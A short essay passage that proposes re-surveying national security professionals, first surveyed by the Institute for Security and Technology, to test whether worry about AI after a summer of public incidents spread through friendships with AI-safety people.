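Because these incidents are public, researchers can also use them to test for contagion. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals about AI before the summer's incidents, with support from the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that many of them had already had to update their predictions in recent months, and that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The institute could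 survey the same people again with the same questions, and also ask which of the incidents they had read about and whether they knew anyone in AI safety. If worry had grown as much among those who knew no one in AI safety as among the rest, friendship would be a poor explanation for the change.
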